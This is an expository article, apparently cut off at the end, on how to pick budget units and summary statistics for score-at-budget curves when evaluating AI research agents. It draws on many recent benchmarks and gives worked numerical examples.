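# Choosing the Budget Unit for Score-at-Budget Curves of AI Research Agents

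## Research agents, their scores and what their runs consume

An AI research agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run experiments and read the results over many steps. This program, called the harness, supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. Developers test such agents on tasks with a measurable outcome, such as speeding up a training script, winning a medal in a past data-science competition, or turning a raw language model into one that follows instructions. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to stop, and can last from minutes to days.

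An agent's score on a run depends on the resources it could use. An agent with a day on a rented GPU (the processor that does most machine-learning work) will usually beat the same agent with an hour. Evaluators therefore fix a budget, which they can count in hours, GPU-hours, tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) or dollars. Agents use these in different proportions, so the choice of unit can affect how they compare.

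### One run, step by step

In an ordinary task, the agent might receive a script that trains a small language model on one GPU, and an instruction to lower the trained model's error on text it has not seen. The harness sends the task description, the script and a list of tools to the agent's own model. This call takes seconds or minutes and uses input tokens for everything the model reads and output tokens for everything it writes, including its reasoning. The GPU set aside for experiments sits idle during the call because the agent's own model normally runs on other machines.

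The reply contains an edit, perhaps a higher learning rate, and the harness writes it into the file, which takes very few resources. The agent then starts the script, which may run for five minutes or five hours. The run uses GPU time and wall-clock time, but no tokens unless the agent checks on progress. When training ends, a test on held-back text produces a score. The harness passes the score and any error messages to the model, which reads them along with the history so far and decides whether to keep the edit, undo it, try something else or stop.

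Most turns of this loop do not improve the best result. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 23-hour run of their system AiScientist on a competition task called Detecting Insults. The system ran 74 experiment cycles and beat its best result 18 times, raising its AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect) from 0.903 to 0.982. The other cycles, about three in four, also used time, tokens and GPU work.

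### Four quantities that grow together

A run accumulates elapsed time, GPU time, tokens and money. How fast each total grows depends on what the agent is doing. Long reasoning mainly adds tokens, while a long training job mainly adds GPU time. An agent's burn rates are the amounts of one resource it uses per unit of another over the whole run, such as dollars per hour.

Agents differ a good deal in these rates. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which has research agents improve other AI systems through training, sorts each run's elapsed time by activity. On one of its five benchmarks, waiting, submitting and grading took 66% of the time in a GPT-6 Astra run and 88% in a Kimi K3 run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) divides time differently and finds that tool execution took 54% to 73% of code-running agents' time, depending on the model.

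Money is a complicated budget unit because it covers both inference, the running of the agent's own model, and experiment compute, the processor time that the agent's code uses. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave several harnesses the same language model, one GPU and 24 hours per task. They estimated that inference cost $12.12 per run in one harness and $1.95 in another, while renting the GPU for a day cost between $24 and $85, depending on the provider. Experiments also cost more than inference in a test by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its agents had continuous access to four GPU nodes and tried to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its harness is probably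 inefficient.

Hours and GPU-hours also differ when a run has more than one GPU. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team of four agents worked for 104 hours to improve a small language model. Each agent had eight GPUs, so the run reserved 3,328 GPU-hours. The whole campaign cost about $12,000, including inference.

Even for a single agent, the cost per input token varies between tasks. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on *ResearchGym*, a benchmark that asks agents to improve on the methods of recent machine-learning papers. On average, the main part of an image-and-text retrieval task took 31.84 million input tokens and $9.66, while that of a reinforcement-learning task took 1.63 million and $1.62. The retrieval task used about twenty times the input tokens for about six times the money.

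Some evaluators count steps instead of any of the four quantities. *FML-bench* (2026), for instance, gives each of six agents 100 optimization steps per task. A step limit is easy to enforce, but one step may be a two-minute check and another a four-hour training job.

### Turning results into scores

Tasks come with their own measures, such as accuracy or seconds of training time, so averaging over several tasks requires normalized scores on a common scale. *AIM* (2026), a study of how agents manage research ideas, scales each result linearly between a baseline and a reference solution. On its video-prediction task, these are 14 and 20 decibels of picture quality, so a result of 17 falls halfway. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an environment in which agents improve other AI systems, measures how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score an agent closes. The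 formula is (*s* − *s*₀)/(1 − *s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting score and *s* the final one. A rise from 0.1767 to 0.5033 on a software-repair test closes about 40% of the gap. ResearchGym divides the agent's result by the published one.

The choice of scale can change how good a result looks. On ResearchGym's continual-learning task, the best of three runs reached an accuracy of 80.42. The agent had started with code for a method that scores 86.75, and the published method, which Garikaparthi and colleagues withheld, scores 88.01. Dividing the run's score by the published result gives 0.91, which seems close. On a scale with 0 at the supplied method and 1 at the published one, the same run gets −5. Both scales rank agents the same way within one task, but they may rank them differently when scores are averaged over many tasks, because a single bad failure can dominate the average on the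 second scale while barely changing it on the first.

Scores go up and down within a run, and a sensible user keeps the best version. Evaluators therefore track the best-so-far score, the highest valid score a run has reached by a given point in its budget. This score never falls, which is a weakness when measurement is noisy, because an agent that tests often enough will eventually get a lucky reading. In the speedrun, the raw records of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed progress, but METR retested their final scripts and found no gain over the starting script.

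Another common figure is best-of-*k*, the highest score among *k* independent runs. It can be far higher than a typical run's score. On the continual-learning task just mentioned, the three runs averaged 30.75 and the best scored 80.42. A best-of-three result also uses three runs' worth of tokens, GPU time and money, although it need not take longer if the runs are done in parallel. Someone also has to identify the best run. Brilliantov and colleagues pooled independent short sessions on past data-science competitions. When they picked the best session by the agents' own validation scores, it ranked on average at the 64th percentile of human entrants. Picking by the hidden test scores, which real users don't have, gave the 71st.

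### Caps and actual spending

A cap is the most that a run may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. Meng and colleagues allowed each agent $500 on each of five benchmarks, or $2,500 in all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol used $161.73 of that (6.5%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used $2,083.50 (83.3%). GPT-6 Sol ended its short runs itself, without hitting a timeout. Describing both agents' runs as "at a budget of $500" is therefore accurate but a poor guide to what they cost.

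Many runs have several caps, and the binding cap is the one that stops the run. *AIM* limits the number of experiments and the elapsed time, and a run ends when it reaches either limit. ResearchGym capped its main runs at $10 in model fees and 12 hours.

What counts against a cap also matters. The 24-hour and 48-hour budgets in *Pro² Agent* (2026) cover everything from web research to producing the final files. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test on tabular data, stops the clock before scoring begins. RSIGym's $500 covers training and testing the system being improved, but the research agent's own inference is billed separately. The $2,083.50 for Opus 5.5 therefore excludes that inference, which many evaluators would count first.

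### The score-at-budget curve

The score-at-budget curve *S*(*b*) is an agent's expected score with a budget of *b*, measured in a stated unit. The expected score is the average over many runs, since the same agent's score on the same task varies between runs.

An evaluator can estimate the curve from logs if each score is recorded with the resources the run had used by then. Here is an invented log of one six-hour run on the training-script task. GPU time costs $3 an hour and tokens cost $2 per million. The starting script scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1.

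| Experiment | Hours elapsed | GPU-hours used | Tokens (millions) | Dollars | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 7.50 | crashed | 0.32 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.60 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 17.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 24.80 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

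The score at a given budget is the best-so-far score in the last row whose entry in that unit's column is within the budget. This run's score is 0.32 at four hours but 0.51 at four million tokens, because experiment 5 had used only 3.9 million tokens when it finished. Each of the four columns gives a step curve with the same heights but with the steps in different places. The last step comes at 4.4 hours, 3.3 GPU-hours, 3.9 million tokens or $17.70.

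The curve is an average over many runs, each of which produces one staircase. Suppose two more runs of the same agent had best-so-far scores of 0.44 and 0.26 at four hours. Averaging these with the first run's 0.32 gives an estimate for *S*(4 hours) of (0.32 + 0.44 + 0.26)/3 = 0.34. In general, the estimate of *S*(*b*) from *n* runs is the sum of the *M*ᵢ(*b*) divided by *n*, where *M*ᵢ(*b*) is the best-so-far score of run *i* after it has spent *b*.

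Score-at-budget curves need a convention for runs that stop early and for runs that have no valid score yet. A run that stops early keeps its last score at every larger budget. Chen and colleagues leave a run out of the average until it has a valid score, so the mean can fall when a weak run joins late. Counting the missing score as zero avoids this dip but lowers the early part of the curve. The period without a score can be long. In ResearchGym, the average wait before a first attempt ranged from 14 minutes on one task to more than four hours on another.

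An agent may work differently when it knows it has longer. In a survey of capability metrics, METR points out that scores read at points along one run are comparable to scores from separate runs at each budget only if a run depends on its past and not on expectations about its future. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this by running one agent under several time limits with almost identical prompts, and its scores at the same hour varied significantly with the limit. The score at hour four of a 24-hour run is therefore an imperfect substitute for the score from a four-hour run. *TML-Bench* uses the stricter method, which takes more total run time, and makes separate runs at caps of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds.

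Published results often appear as a scatter plot of final score against average spending, with one dot per agent. The RSIGym totals can be plotted this way. Claude Opus 5 closed 48% of the gap on average and spent $1,910.39 over its five runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed 43% for $1,095.60, and GPT-6 Sol closed 21% for $161.73. A line through these dots would not show how any single agent's score changes with spending. The plot doesn't show whether Opus 5 was already ahead of DeepSeek when it had spent $1,095.60, or what GPT-6 Sol would have scored had it continued. Each agent also determined its own position on the spending axis by deciding when to stop.

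A second data point per agent helps only a little. When Meng and colleagues doubled Opus 5's allowance on a test of command-line work, its spending rose from $440.11 to $868.65 and its score was 0.06 lower. With only one run at each allowance, the difference in score could easily be chance.

With full curves for several agents, rather than single points, an evaluator can check whether the order of the agents depends on the size of the budget. The evaluator can also check whether the order changes when the same runs are plotted against tokens or dollars instead of hours.

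## What a curve shows that a single score does not

A low score can mean that an agent is unable to do a task, or only that its budget was too small. A second score at a larger budget helps to tell the two apart. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has agents write training material for another model, normally within 45 minutes. It also gave an agent based on Kimi K3 180 minutes on the same 24 tasks, and the agent's average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The material has to be the right difficulty for the other model, and the agent can only find this out by running that model on a draft and adjusting, which takes time. The longer limit also changed which of the three groups of tasks had the highest score, from AutomationBench at 45 minutes to Terminal-Bench-Science at 180.

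### Four ways to reduce a curve to a number

METR's survey of capability metrics describes the usual ways to summarise a score-at-budget curve *S*(*b*) in one number. Evaluators most often report the score at a fixed budget, *S*(*b̄*), with the same *b̄* for every agent. This is enough when all the curves level off at a low budget, because any *b̄* above that budget would give the same result. It is also enough for someone who knows they will always spend *b̄*.

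The score at the plateau is *S*(*b*) at a budget where the curve has become nearly flat, and is meant to capture the best an agent can do at any reasonable expense. If the curve keeps rising, there is no such score. Even if it does flatten, someone has to decide how flat is flat enough. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

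*g* = (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *B* is the largest budget tested. They treat a curve as flat if *g* is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at a tenth of the slope at the agent's most cost-effective point, and admits that any such number is somewhat arbitrary.

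A plateau score also leaves out the cost of reaching it. Ord estimated from a METR chart of software tasks that work that would take a person an hour cost about $0.40 with Grok 4 at its cheapest, and $13 at the start of its plateau.

Another option is to fix a score *s̄* and report the smallest budget that reaches it, *S*⁻¹(*s̄*) = inf{*b* : *S*(*b*) ≥ *s̄*}. This value is finite only for agents that reach *s̄*. It is enough to compare agents if their curves differ only by a constant factor in budget, because the ratio between their budgets is then the same at every score. It is also useful when a task has become too easy to separate agents by score. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of packing 26 circles, a geometry problem on which two methods came within 0.001 of the best known result after 0.67 million tokens. Beyond that point, the task mainly measures how fast a method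 reaches a top score.

Finally, an evaluator can report returns to expenditure, or how fast the score rises with the budget. If the curve is a straight line against the logarithm of *b*, the natural figure is the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If it follows a power law, the elasticity (the percentage rise in score for each 1% rise in budget) is constant. Some curves fit neither pattern. Returns matter most when curves keep rising, but they don't show which agent is ahead at a given budget.

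METR also lists measures that compare agents with people. One is the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still matches a human who spends the same amount.

### When two curves cross

Suppose that agent A scores 0.40 with a budget of $1 and gains 0.10 with each tenfold increase, while agent B scores 0.20 with $1 and gains 0.25. Their curves are *S*_A(*b*) = 0.40 + 0.10 log₁₀ *b* and *S*_B(*b*) = 0.20 + 0.25 log₁₀ *b*. They cross at about $21.50, where both agents score 0.53. The summaries then disagree about which agent is better:

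| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Score at $100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Cost of reaching 0.50 | $10 | $16 | A |
| Cost of reaching 0.60 | $100 | $40 | B |
| Gain per tenfold budget | 0.10 | 0.25 | B |

Every number in the table is correct, but a single number per agent can give only one ranking, and the ranking of these agents changes at $21.50. Averaging each curve over a range of budgets doesn't solve this, because the result depends on the range. An average from $1 to $10 favours A, and one from $10 to $1,000 favours B.

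### A change of leader during 24 hours

A crossing of this kind may have occurred in a large test of engineering agents. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved improving the software that trains and runs AI models. Eleven tasks concern single operations, such as a type of matrix multiplication, and have a 12-hour budget. The other 14, five on larger components and nine on whole systems, have a 24-hour budget. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and the other five models ran in OpenAI's Codex, so the test compares combinations of model and harness. An agent that tried to finish early received a prompt to continue.

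To combine results across tasks, Hu and colleagues use ranks instead of normalized scores. For *K* agents and a group *G* of tasks, an agent's rank score is

100 / (|*G*| (*K* − 1)) × Σ (*K* − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the agent's place on each task and the sum runs over the tasks in *G*. With six agents, first place on a task is worth 100, second place 80 and last place 0, and the rank score is the average over tasks. These are the two leading agents' rank scores at three points in the budget:

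| Share of budget used | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| 100% | 75.2 | 91.2 |

Other agents overtook Astra, whose own solutions did not get worse, since a best-so-far score can't fall. The overall order of the six agents stayed the same from the halfway point on, although on three tasks the agent leading at halfway did not win.

The early lead is weak evidence by itself. A gap of 4.8 points is about a quarter of a place per task, or six places over 25 tasks. Hu and colleagues counted only one run per model and task, the most recently started, so chance could account for a gap of that size. Claude's lead at halfway is twice as large, and its final lead is more than three times as large. Ranks also don't reflect margins, so a win by 1% counts as much as a win by 50%. The scores at 25% come from full-length runs, and an agent that knew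 it had only a quarter of the time might have worked differently, as Brilliantov and colleagues found with their own agent.

The evidence is firmer that a short test would have missed some improvement. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half. Most of these gains were small (the median was about 3% among runs that already had a positive score at halfway), but 33 runs gained more than 10%. The timing depended on the kind of task. The median run on a component reached 90% of its final score after 11.5% of its budget, while the median run on a whole system needed 40.8%. A cut-off at a quarter of the budget would therefore have been late enough for most component tasks but too early for most system tasks.

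### Why curves flatten

Scores can rise again after a long plateau, so stopping a run or a whole evaluation when they level off can miss later gains. In Infrathon, 51 runs set a new best score after going at least a quarter of their budget without one. On a task about compressing the memory used in video generation, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then reached 8.58.

An average over many runs can also flatten because agents stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent itself ended about two thirds of the runs. A run's score no longer changes after it stops, so the slope of the average curve at any time is the share of runs still active multiplied by their average rate of gain.

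Between an early part of the budget (10% to 35%) and a late part (the last 40%), the slope fell from 79.7 to 9.1 points per full budget, while the share of runs still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The curve flattened both because fewer runs were still working and because those runs improved more slowly. On a logarithmic scale, where these two factors add up, runs stopping early account for ln(0.81/0.44) / ln(79.7/9.1), or about 28% of the flattening. The agents that stopped still had room to improve, since runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the others stopped, but kept working, gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline.

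Early stopping also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 typically used about a fifth of its allowed time. It ranked last of the seven models by gain per unit of allowed time, but second by gain per unit of time worked. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the score and the share of the budget used.

Other agents keep spending after their scores stop improving. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), where agents prepare data to train a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached its best score on a test of command-line work after spending $90.23 on training. It then spent another $96.74 without beating that score. A chart of final score against total spending would place this run at $186.97, about twice what the result required, while the run's curve shows that improvement stopped at $90.23.

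### Larger budgets outside AI research

AISI has varied budgets over a much wider range, but it tested agents on cybersecurity, programming, mathematics and medical questions, not research-agent tasks. The results still show how much the choice of budget can matter, and how much this differs between tests.

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and five times without that feedback. The table gives the average gain from the usual budget to the largest budget tested. Where practice varies, the usual budget is the upper end of the range.

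| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

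A small gain in the last column can occur because the curve is flat or because the budget grew little. HealthBench scores hardly changed although the budget grew about 600-fold, so those curves are flat. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by only 37%, and a gain of 1.3 points over that range corresponds to about nine points per tenfold increase. By AISI's rule, all six models were still improving when the test ended.

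The flat curves also depend on the setup. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model kept submitting equivalent answers. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, this rule stopped over 90% of the unsuccessful runs, well before they used up their tokens. A different harness might have used the remaining budget better.

Newer models tended to benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving, though this test included only twelve problems. If this pattern holds generally, a small fixed budget will understate the newest models' abilities most and make progress between generations look slower than it is.

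AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* gives an example from cybersecurity. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, horizons have trended upward about 60% more steeply at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

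This is because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon. The same could happen to research agents when some tasks need much longer experiments than others, but AISI did not test this.

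The leading model can also change with the budget when models simply answer questions. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models on three sets of questions, with seven limits on answer length from 64 to 4,096 tokens. With a 256-token limit, LLaMA-3.3 70B solved 62.4% of school mathematics problems and GPT-OSS 20B solved about 49%. With a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS solved about 95% and LLaMA 78%. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

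Part of the explanation could be that some models write longer answers, which a low limit cuts off before the result appears. Guedes de Souza and Panisson checked this by comparing the models only on questions that all four had finished. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still led on the school problems. At the lowest limits, too few questions were left for a test, so the lead at those limits remains unexplained. On a set of competition problems at the highest limit, GPT-OSS led across all questions, but Qwen-3 32B led on those that every model had finished.

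Which ranking is right depends on the purpose. An unfinished answer should count as a failure for someone who has to work within the limit, but not for someone who wants to know what a model can do with a large enough budget. The same applies to a research agent whose best training job is still running when its time is up.

### The case for a single number

Long runs are expensive. Infrathon reserved 11,376 GPU-hours for its 150 runs. If each run had been a quarter as long, the same GPU-hours would have allowed four runs per model and task, and chance would have affected the ranking much less. An evaluator with a fixed amount of money can use longer runs to cover a wider range of budgets, but can then afford fewer repetitions, which makes the results less reliable.

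Once an evaluator has decided on long runs, though, the curve adds little cost, because it can be drawn from the logs of those runs. The exception is a task where scoring is expensive or noisy, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

The early part of a curve may also predict the later part. *EdgeBench* (2026), which covers 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of agents' work, finds that average scores follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time closely enough to forecast later scores from earlier ones. Such forecasts could shorten long evaluations, though they still need several scores from early in the curve. The pattern holds for averages over many tasks, but a single run can stall for hours and then jump.

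Readers may prefer a single number because they have to choose one agent. METR's survey includes a summary for this purpose, the expenditure-adjusted score. It requires a function *U*(*s*, *b*) for how much someone values a score of *s* that cost *b*. The adjusted score *ŝ* is then the score that would be equally valuable if it were free:

*U*(*ŝ*, 0) = max over *b* of *U*(*S*(*b*), *b*)

For agents A and B from the earlier example, suppose the net value of a score *s* at a budget of *b* dollars is *V* × *s* − *b*, where *V* is what a score of 1 is worth in dollars. If *V* is $200, the best budget for A is about $9, for a net value of $90, and the best budget for B is about $22, for a net value of $85, so A is the better choice. If *V* is $1,000, B is better, with a net value of $600 compared with $520 for A. A single number that settles the choice for one user may therefore point to the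 wrong agent for a user with more at stake. An evaluator needs both agents' curves to calculate the best choice for each user.

A single score works best when curves have already flattened. All six models in AISI's tests levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a single score at that budget leaves out almost nothing. Establishing this required tests at larger budgets, which would need to be repeated for newer models or a different harness.

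### What a logarithmic axis hides

Budgets in these tests can vary by a factor of a hundred or more, so evaluators often use a logarithmic axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the budget by the same amount. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord argues that such charts make progress look cheaper than it is. Each equal gain along a straight line costs several times as much as the one before, even though the line suggests steady improvement. Agent B gains 0.25 when its budget goes from $1 to $10, and another 0.25 from $10 to $100. These two steps look identical on the chart, although the first costs $9 and the second costs $90.

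A straight line is also poor evidence that an agent is using its budget well. Ord points to experiments in which a model answered the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, and researchers counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. Those results also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. A research agent that learned nothing from its experiments and just kept trying could produce a similar curve.

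Readers may also compare scores at very different budgets. When OpenAI published results for its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles, the lower-budget version of o3 used more than ten times as much computation as the lowest-budget version of the older o1, and the higher-budget version used more than a thousand times as much. The o3 scores were higher, but the two models' budgets did not overlap, so the chart could not show how they compared at equal budgets. Ord proposes testing both models over a shared range of budgets. If the newer model's curve is only shifted to the left, the model reaches each score on a budget smaller by a constant factor. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau a more important improvement.

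Logarithmic axes are still useful. They keep low budgets visible, and because equal distances stand for equal ratios, readers can see one agent's horizontal lead directly from the gap between two curves. A note next to the chart can state how much more budget the last improvement took. For the cybersecurity horizons, the note would be that a budget 20 times as large made the horizon about seven times as long. The number of tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from about 1.3 million to 3.6 million.

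## Wall-clock time as the budget

Wall-clock time, or elapsed time, is the time between the start and the end of a run, including every delay. For an agent that does one thing at a time, it is the sum of four parts:

*T* = generation + execution + queueing + idle waiting

Generation is the time the agent's model takes to write its output. Execution is the time that tools and experiments take to run. Queueing is the time that requests wait for the provider's servers, for instance after the agent has hit a rate limit (a cap on requests or tokens per minute). Idle waiting is time in which nothing useful happens, as when an agent sleeps for an hour although its training job ends after 20 minutes. The agent's choices affect all four parts, but so do the provider, the machine and the evaluator:

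| Part | What the agent determines | What others determine |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | number of tokens | tokens per second (provider) |
| Execution | which code to run | speed of the processor and network (machine) |
| Queueing | number of requests | server load and rate limits (provider) |
| Idle waiting | time between checks | access to shared GPUs (evaluator) |

Logs do not always show how a run's time was spent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system in which a lead agent hires other agents, receives each model reply in one piece, so its logs cannot separate queueing time from generation time.

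Evaluators also have to decide when the clock starts. On the software tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), preparing the agent and its isolated environment took 31–48% of the total time, tools 13–24%, and the model's reasoning 40–45%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) times agents that operate a desktop computer and excludes preparation. The choice matters for runs of a few minutes but much less for runs of many hours.

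### Limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, from October 2026, sets time limits and measures how agents use the time. Its four tasks come from astronomy and genomics. An agent with one GPU has to work out which published specialist model to use, if any, and run it correctly, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the time limit, the agent's own language model, the information the agent received, how its reasoning was handled and how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer. They ran every combination five times, which came to 8,640 runs with three sizes of the Qwen model. Further models and tests brought the total to 18,240.

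They limited time instead of steps because steps vary so much in length, and they rejected a token limit because it would constrain only the agent's own model and not the code it runs. These are the median figures for each model:

| Model | Tokens per second | Steps per minute | Share of time running tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-35B | 127 | 7.2 | 70% |
| Qwen-122B | 83 | 6.0 | 59% |
| Qwen-397B | 70 | 6.1 | 55% |
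| Step-3.7-Flash | 94 | 6.0 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 3.6 | 73% |

The smallest Qwen model generates text 1.8 times as fast as the largest but takes only 1.2 times as many steps per minute. Both spend five to six seconds per step running code, and faster generation does not shorten that time.

The time limit mattered far more for Claude Sonnet 5 than for the other models. The researchers measured its effect as the gap between the average scores at the best and worst limits, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. On the three tasks where a specialist model helps, this ratio was 1.6 to 1.9 for Sonnet 5 and at most 0.5 for Qwen-397B. The researchers conclude that faster inference, which lets a model do more before the limit, does not explain the difference, since Sonnet 5 took the fewest steps per minute and spent the largest share of its time running code. In the table,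 Qwen-122B writes at almost the same speed as Sonnet 5, but its scores changed little with the limit, which supports their conclusion. The cause is still unknown, but a short limit may have left Sonnet 5 with too few experiments, because its code ran for about 12 seconds per step, roughly twice as long as that of the Qwen models.

With a 20-minute limit instead of a 5-minute one, the smallest Qwen model closed less of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model, and the largest closed more. The average share closed fell by 0.067 for the smallest and rose by 0.025 for the largest. These averages exclude the roughly 19% of main runs that submitted nothing before the limit, so they can fall when a longer limit lets weak runs finish. When the researchers kept only combinations with at least three finished runs at every limit, the smallest model's decline disappeared.

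### Deadlines, people and enforcement

A time budget suits work with a deadline, such as an overnight slot on a shared cluster. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied the effect of deadlines on simulated laboratory decisions, not on research agents. A model had to accept or reject a sample, and if its answer came too late, the system rejected the sample by default. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers would have improved on the default by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.05 for its on-time answers, on a scale where accepting a good sample is worth 1. Answers that took longer to reason out were often more valuable, but the system discarded them when they missed the deadline.

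This makes it risky to measure quality and speed separately and then combine them. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which half of all answers arrive on time. If on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35, the average gain ignoring lateness is 0.20, and multiplying it by the on-time rate predicts a gain of 0.10. The real gain is half of 0.05, or 0.025. To measure what an agent achieves by a deadline, an evaluator therefore has to impose that deadline in the test.

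Wall-clock time also lets evaluators compare agents with human researchers, who have no token count. An evaluator can give a person and an agent the same eight hours and the same GPU. The comparison is imperfect because the agent works without breaks and an hour of its work costs a different amount from an hour of the person's.

Time limits are also easy to enforce because the evaluator needs only a clock, not the provider's token counts or bills. *TML-Bench* stops the agent at the limit and counts a run as timed out if it goes over by more than a small margin, even if it has already produced a submission. *MorpheusAI* (2026), in which agents build simulations of living tissue, allows four hours from the start of the agent's process. It blocks new simulations in the last ten minutes so that the agent can finish its files, and the agent can check the remaining time at any point.

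A program that checks the clock only between steps enforces a time limit less strictly. *GateTruth* (2026), a study of chip-design benchmarks, uses this method and warns that one long model call or tool call can overshoot the limit. A research agent could start a six-hour training job a minute before its time is up, so the evaluator must be able to stop a running job.

### Parallel agents

A time limit does not restrict how many agents work at once. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown points out that multi-agent methods raise performance by using more inference, and he proposes plotting performance against compute. A time axis hides much of that extra inference. Eight agents running in parallel for six hours use about eight times as many tokens as one agent, but both results are plotted at six hours.

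*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general formulas. If step *o* takes time *t*(*o*) and costs *c*(*o*), then

*T* = max over paths *p* of Σ *t*(*o*), with the sum over the steps in *p*

*C* = Σ *c*(*o*), with the sum over all steps

Elapsed time depends only on the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the output of the one before, while cost includes every step. Extra work that runs in parallel with that chain therefore adds to the cost but not to the time.

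How much spending rises depends on how the agents divide the work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports a software task in which GPT-6 Astra built the processor, graphics and sound of a retro games console. One agent took 27.0 minutes, two took 20.9 and four took 7.5, which amounts to at most 27, 42 and 30 agent-minutes. Four agents were 3.6 times as fast as one and used at most 11% more agent time, because the task split neatly into parts. This is a single task, chosen as an illustration. Spending does multiply when every agent works for the whole period, as in the four-agent Athanor campaign.

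The faster result is an advantage for a user whose only constraint is a deadline, but a comparison between models should limit the number of agents as well as the time. Fixing the number of GPUs is not enough, because it restricts parallel experiments but not parallel inference, which usually runs on the provider's machines.

### Server load, rate limits and hardware

How long an agent takes also depends on how many other people are using the same servers. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they ran on a single GPU. When the server handled 56 requests at once instead of 8, its total output tripled, but the share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, because each answer had time for only about 600 tokens before the deadline, down from 1,500.

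That test put an extreme load on one machine. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, generation speed varied between runs of the same model by 16% to 26% (standard deviation divided by the mean). Sonnet 5 spent only 27% of its time on generation, so its 16% variation would change the length of a run by about 4%. When an agent spends most of its time on experiments, the length of its run depends less on the provider's load and more on the speed of the machine that runs its code.

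Other evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks include some model training. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran version 2 with its usual time and memory limits and again without them. Here are four of the models:

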